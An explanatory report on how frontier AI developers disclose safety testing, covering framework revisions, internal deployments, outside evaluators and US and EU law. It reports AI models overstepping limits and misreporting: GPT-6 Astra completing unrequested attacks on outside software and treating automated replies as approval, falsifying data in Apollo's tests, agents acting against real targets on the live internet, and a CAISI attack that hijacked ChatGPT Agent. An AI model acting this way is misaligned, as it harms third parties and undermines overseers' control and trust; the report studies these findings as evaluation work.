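| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
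| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across all eight revisions, developers did not fully announce 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent), including 118 (30 per cent) that they did not announce at all. Partial announcements are common because developers often describe a revision by theme. A reader learns that something about safeguards has changed, for example, but has to compare the two texts to find the details.

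When Zhu included xAI's revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to clearly announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

Some of the examples directly concern testing. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The next version left this to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments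 in version 3.0, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding these changes. The people who write a changelog may describe the revision as they understand it and overlook changes to individual sentences. That would explain why many changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings go unannounced more often. Zhu thinks the pattern fits an older idea from the study of organisations, that they publicise what they add more than what they loosen. The writers may also be keener on the new measures.

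The numbers depend on Zhu's judgement, which no other person checked. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies studied. Two other Claude models, working from a sample, agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a developer had announced them fully or partly fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The rates also depend on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped them by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64 per cent is unusual.

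Developers can make every change visible by publishing a redline, a copy of the text with each change marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it left two of them unclear or unmentioned. Because a redline doesn't show which changes matter, Zhu proposes that developers also list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

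### Models at work inside the company

Developers normally publish a system card when customers get the model, but their own staff may have been using it for some time by then. In the institute's survey, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Some models never reach customers. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so no release-day report would have described it.

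*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts that developers should report about internally deployed models. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it has a privileged task, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Other researchers use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues also include models sold to the public because these can do the same sensitive work inside the company, often with more access.

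Some have argued that a misaligned or compromised model used inside an AI developer could distort safety research, insert flaws into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. California law and the EU Code both touch on internal use, but neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

| Subject | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues want disclosed |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on tests of automated AI research; the share of the company's internal computing they use |
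| Usage | The tasks they do; whether they typically work for seconds, hours or days without human direction; the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors; results on tests of misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access; what the company does when a model behaves worryingly |

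Developers have reasons to hold some of this back. Disclosing a sudden rise in the computing power that internal models use could alert rivals to a new project and push them to speed up their own. Details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries, delaying sensitive facts and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They want new test scores with every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

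Companies already publish fragments of this information. Anthropic has reported that staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has reported that its research team used its coding product to monitor and debug a training run. An outside researcher, David Rein of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These examples support the claim that companies can disclose more without revealing much to rivals.

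The proposal works less well for facts that would embarrass a developer. A company that lets a model work for days without review may not want even a regulator to know, and Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove that concern. They argue that finding such practices early is in the developer's interest. That may be true over several years, but it may not persuade a manager concerned with this quarter. The recommended tests may also become uninformative, since the best models score close to the maximum.

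### Three verdicts on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so this is a good subject for comparing their reports. The table lists recent conclusions from the three companies. The OpenAI entry is based on InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian news report on the November release. The Google entry is based on Samadi, who traced how the documents for the older Gemini 3 Pro relate to each other.

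| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Has crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons | High, which requires safeguards before release | Has reached no critical capability level |
| Where a reader should look for the evidence | The system card, together with the earlier card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI's system cards, including any earlier ones they rely on | A short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods |

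Readers can't use the table to rank the companies' current models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Announcements*, and Google made a newer model generally available the next day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The labels wouldn't be comparable even for models released on the same day, because each company defines its own thresholds, and a single model could cross Anthropic's lower threshold but stay below Google's.

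The labels are also coarse. According to InfoCity, OpenAI gave the same High rating in biology and chemistry to GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. A customer choosing between Astra and Sol learns from the rating that both need safeguards, but not which would be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon. Samadi makes a similar criticism of the scorecard for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Readers may remember only the rating, not the tests behind it.

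To judge a conclusion, readers need the kinds of detail that STREAM and audit cards ask for. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card is a useful exercise. A summary can't include everything, and its passage on chemistry and biology gives a reader the following starting points for the detailed chapters:

| Question | In the summary's passage on chemistry and biology | What to look for in the detailed chapters |
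|---|---|---|
| Testers | None named | Their expertise, and who chose and paid them |
| Attempts | No number | Attempts per tester, and whether the score is an average or the best result |
| Baseline | Claude Mythos 5.1, from which the new model "differed only modestly" | A comparison with people, including how much time and help they had |
| Threshold | Crossed for known weapons, not for novel ones | The result that would have led to the opposite conclusion |
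| Outside check | None mentioned, though the summary does report one for automated AI research | Whether outsiders saw the transcripts and could publish a disagreement |

Anthropic's main argument in the passage depends on its earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel weapons because of certain weaknesses. It says Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several" of these, which leaves open which ones did improve. A reader needs the Mythos 5.1 card to find out what the weaknesses were. In that card, Anthropic admits to "some uncertainty" about its judgement. If it was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too, because the two models are so similar and the reasoning is the same.

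Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro defines the critical capability levels and gives reasons for thinking the model had not reached them. Samadi points out that, according to the supplement on methods, some of the scores for competitors' models came from the competitors themselves. Google may have had good reasons to use those scores, but a reader would want to know that different companies ran the tests being compared, perhaps with different tools and amounts of effort.

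Samadi's other cases include two reports that handle the same subject better. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Readers can therefore separate the claim about the model from the claim about the safeguards and ask for evidence on each. In the card for Claude Opus 4, an older model, Anthropic described three possible results: evidence that rules out the dangerous ability, evidence that establishes it, and an uncertain zone between them. The model fell into the uncertain zone, and Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway. Samadi's article is self-published and covers only eight documents, all from before the summer of 2026, so it is more useful as a guide to reading such reports than as evidence of what companies now do.

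### What a reader can still infer

Reports from very different companies often omit the same information: how hard the testers tried, how well people did on the same task, how independent the outside testers were, and what the model was already doing inside the company. A careful reader can still learn a good deal from these reports, because some statements need less supporting detail than others.

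A report that a model has a dangerous ability is usually stronger evidence than a report that it lacks one, since testers who find nothing may not have tried hard enough. Samadi notes that OpenAI acknowledged this in the card for o1, an older reasoning model, by calling its results a lower bound on the risk. The exception is a precautionary classification like the one for Claude Opus 4, where the developer treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule the ability out. Such a decision reflects the company's caution and is only weak evidence of what the model can do.

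Statements that reflect badly on the developer also deserve more trust. Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the test, so the finding is probably real. A claim that a model is the company's safest yet would need much more support, because the company would want to publish it whether or not it was true. But an unfavourable result doesn't make the rest of a report reliable, since a company can admit a moderate weakness and leave out a serious one.

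Comparisons are safest between two reports from the same company, provided the tests, the safeguards and the wording of the threshold have stayed the same. The wording is harder to check than it should be. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework with a changed text under the same address or version number, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on its legal duties, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the old texts. Readers who expect to rely on a system card can protect themselves by saving a dated copy of it, and of the framework it refers to, on the day the card comes out.

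## Having outsiders check the developer's claims

Companies tend to call any outside check on their claims "third-party evaluation", but the term covers three kinds of check, and a company could pass any one of them and fail the other two. Suppose the company behind the hypothetical biology model claims that its repaired filter works. One outsider could attack the filter with a fresh team of biologists. Another could read the company's 690 test conversations and judge whether they support the claim. A third could check whether the executive who signed the release decision had no responsibility for the launch date, as the company's rules require.

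| Job | Access | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model afresh | The product as sold and a version without safeguards; the chain of thought; enough queries | Weeks, for attacks that take many attempts | Freedom to choose the tests and publish failures |
| Reviewing the developer's evidence | The unredacted report, the results behind it and staff who can answer questions | Weeks of reading, and a second round if the developer revises its report | Freedom to reject the conclusion publicly and to describe what the developer removed |
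| Auditing whether the developer followed its rules | Decision records, logs and interviews, including on models that never reach customers | Repeated visits, because the rules apply all year | No other business with the company, and no say for the audited managers in choosing the auditor |

### Testing the model afresh

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from several outside testers. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ran a virology test that OpenAI had also run and on which human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI scored Astra at 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio left out the questions the model refused and got 57.8 per cent on a pre-release version. The gap between OpenAI's two scores implies that Astra refused about 7 per cent of the questions. Leaving those out puts OpenAI's score at about 60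 per cent, which roughly agrees with SecureBio's.

AISI designed a new test because models had recently attacked real open-source software. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to each command, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

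OpenAI's own results, by contrast, favour Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at doing only what it was authorised to do.

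Both findings can be true, because employees' coding tasks probably seldom combine a nearly impossible goal with an open route to the internet, and AISI built its test around that combination. OpenAI's figures are a better guide to everyday coding, while AISI's better indicate what might happen if a customer let the model work unsupervised on a hard security problem without classifiers.

Readers of the card could easily have missed the conflict. OpenAI published AISI's finding in the card but left it out of the seven-point safety overview at the start. The later passage has no figure for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so readers couldn't tell that Astra had done worse until AISI published the comparison on September 28. The card's figure for the behaviour is 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. AISI's later figure is more than twice as high, and there is no explanation for the difference in the card's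 change log or in Help Net Security.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. When AISI explicitly ruled out the internet, the count reported in the card fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

AISI thinks the main weakness of its test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If the model attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But a model can be wrong about this, as Claude Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

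Short test windows make outside checks harder. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. However, 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples mentioned being tested, depending on its reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

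Outsiders can also find less than the developer. Irregular, the contractor in whose test environment Claude models had reached real systems, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system, in runs that lasted many hours and could use up to 64 helper agents. An outsider's weaker result may therefore mean only that the outsider had less time or computing power.

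AISI's next test supported OpenAI's more alarming assessment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and no human security team defended the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

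The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested products as well as models. In July 2025 it red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. The team at first thought the product's other defences made these useless to an attacker, but later combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer for that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The case shows why testing teams need experts in both software security and AI, and enough time to re-examine their first findings.

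A government institute can also compare models from companies that would not test each other's. In a joint assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

An independent test can still be flawed, though. In the incident AISI disclosed in August, it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled this. OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions, points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI has since published an account of its security changes and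 an investigation into why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

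METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's reviewers, who had seen additional non-public material, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. They did not find that the risk was high. The claim could be true even if the report's support for it is inadequate, but outsiders would then have little basis for believing it.

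The developer may also change the report during the review. METR (2026) published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and explained the differences in an appendix. In March it had also published two reviews of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, one of the text dated February 11 and one of the revised text it received on March 3. If METR had reviewed only the final text, readers couldn't have told whether the company's original argument had held up.

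METR also combined testing with review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, see the models' chains of thought, and examine private evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

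Such reviews remain optional. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### What an auditor could vouch for

Auditing whether a company follows its own rules is the least developed of the three jobs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. The last column gives illustrative statements for the biology company.

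| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might then claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system, with much of the information coming from the company | "The filter withstood our attacks, assuming the company gave us the version it sells." |
| 2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks | "Records and interviews confirm that the company retested the filter before release." |
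| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions left | "We examined every relevant system and found no model or failed test missing from the company's reports." |
| 4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | "The company has not hidden anything that would change our conclusion." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 4 is especially hard because an auditor who reads every record still can't rule out a training run that left no record. The auditor would also need an independent way to account for the company's computers.

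An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if an assumption stops being true. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A separate body, modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants, would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

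The paper has several authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain work if companies adopted its proposal. Its argument doesn't depend on who carries out the audits, but their interest is a good reason to have someone else judge how good the auditors are.

### Who pays and who may publish

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator. These promises did not specify who would pay the evaluators or what they could publish.

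Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A critical report could therefore put that joint business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

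Anthropic is also discussing pilots that non-profits would pay for themselves. This would remove the fee, but the non-profits would still depend on the company for access and could do only the work that donors will fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

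Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. They feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work.

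Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

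A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a new training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, for example, the developer would want to keep the method confidential, but readers would need to know about it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which lets the company decide disputed cases.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, Balesni's former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. If employees stay silent, an evaluator might never hear about a problem that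 isn't in the documents.

### The first embedded teams

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that a small team with access to everything will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His objection applies to any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but six people could investigate one question thoroughly.

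OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table follows thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
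| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access; a broader test of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
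| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo will have much longer than the three days it had with Astra. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

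Thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR's project is also narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed. The three dismissed employees, who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with the company, but they know what its employees can see. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet standardised embedded assessments, and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

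In all four projects, evaluators test models or examine OpenAI's evidence about them. None is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, for example whether staff now pause a test when they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

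## What the laws require

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in the United States and Europe began to legally require testing and reporting that developers had done voluntarily. Most of the stricter US proposals failed or lost their strictest parts before they became law. Illinois is the first US state to require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

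### A federal order and a vetoed bill

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their red-team results to the federal government. Developers did not have to publish the results, and the order gave no official the power to stop a release. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that most state bills still use the order's computing threshold as their reference point.

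In 2024 California considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that passed the same threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely. They would have had to assess each model before deployment, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance under standards set by a new state board. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

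Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, though he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The first objection is an argument for covering more models, but the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the largest. His demand for evidence had more influence on what followed.

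### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a warning. AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have access to that information. It also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as a search engine.

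The group's approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the approach into practice, explains that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and has public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

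The same few people have shaped many of these rules. Cuéllar, who also contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. One of that report's advisers is at OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. CSIS notes similar overlaps between California and the EU, which help explain why their rules look alike.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its most extensive requirements apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a transparency report for each model, and must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including their risk thresholds,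 their use of outside testers and how they protect unreleased model weights.

Suppose the hypothetical biology company has grown large enough for SB 53 to cover it, and its framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model. If it skips the test for one model, it breaks the law. A competitor that promises outside tests only "where appropriate" can legally skip one. Because SB 53 sets no testing standards of its own, a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

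When a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder for developers to weaken a commitment without telling anyone, as they often did in the revisions Zhu studied. But the law doesn't require a marked-up copy, so a developer might justify a revision in general terms and not mention every change.

Earlier versions of the bill asked for more. To satisfy opponents, legislators:

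- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- made assessments of models used inside the company confidential instead of public;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

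SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone may soon die or be seriously hurt, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of incident, three of which involve harm that has already happened, such as an injury resulting from the theft of model weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer had designed a test to provoke that behaviour. Many near misses fall outside this definition. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the added risk was catastrophic.

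Employees responsible for managing such risks may report violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to act. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These provisions do not cover reports to outside evaluators, so they might not help someone in the position of the two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs for communicating with evaluators. OpenAI disputes that this was the reason. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

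### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The changes cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act takes effect on January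 1, 2027.

Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word, but some duties are stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers must pay its costs and tell it who their main owners are. But CSIS points out that New York removed the whistleblower protections that were in the first draft, and calls this a missed opportunity.

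Illinois came next. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, deals with several of the problems that have troubled voluntary evaluations:

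| Problem | Illinois rule |
|---|---|
| An auditor hopes for more business | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| The developer withholds evidence | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| The auditor might leak secrets | The developer may ban note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises |
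| Bad findings stay private | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days |

The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to describe any material departures from the rules, the methods used and the auditors' conflicts of interest.

The auditor only has to check whether the developer has complied with the act and with its own framework. It doesn't have to test any model or judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The state is entitled only to the redacted report. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". The ban clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a firm that runs a joint business group with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

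Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who check AI models. In its original form, SB 813 proposed letting private bodies designated by the state certify AI models, and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

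### Federal access by agreement

The Trump administration has generally opposed regulating AI developers, but it changed its position somewhat because of Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS reports that after Anthropic's restricted release of the model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models "after they've been proven safe".

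Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much access officials get or what happens if they find a serious problem. CAISI, the federal testing centre, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September is also voluntary and has no penalties.

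The US government does have compulsory powers. On June 12 it issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable. But export controls restrict who may use a model and don't require anyone to test it.

### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must also assess and reduce those risks in other ways, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. By contrast, a developer could meet SB 53's disclosure duties with a framework that promises very little testing.

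CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, without details of how to comply. The EU Code of Practice supplies the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show some other way of meeting the same legal duties. The hardest argument was over outside evaluation, which the act treats as optional. Industry complained that the Code went beyond the law, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and signatories' reports must reflect this.

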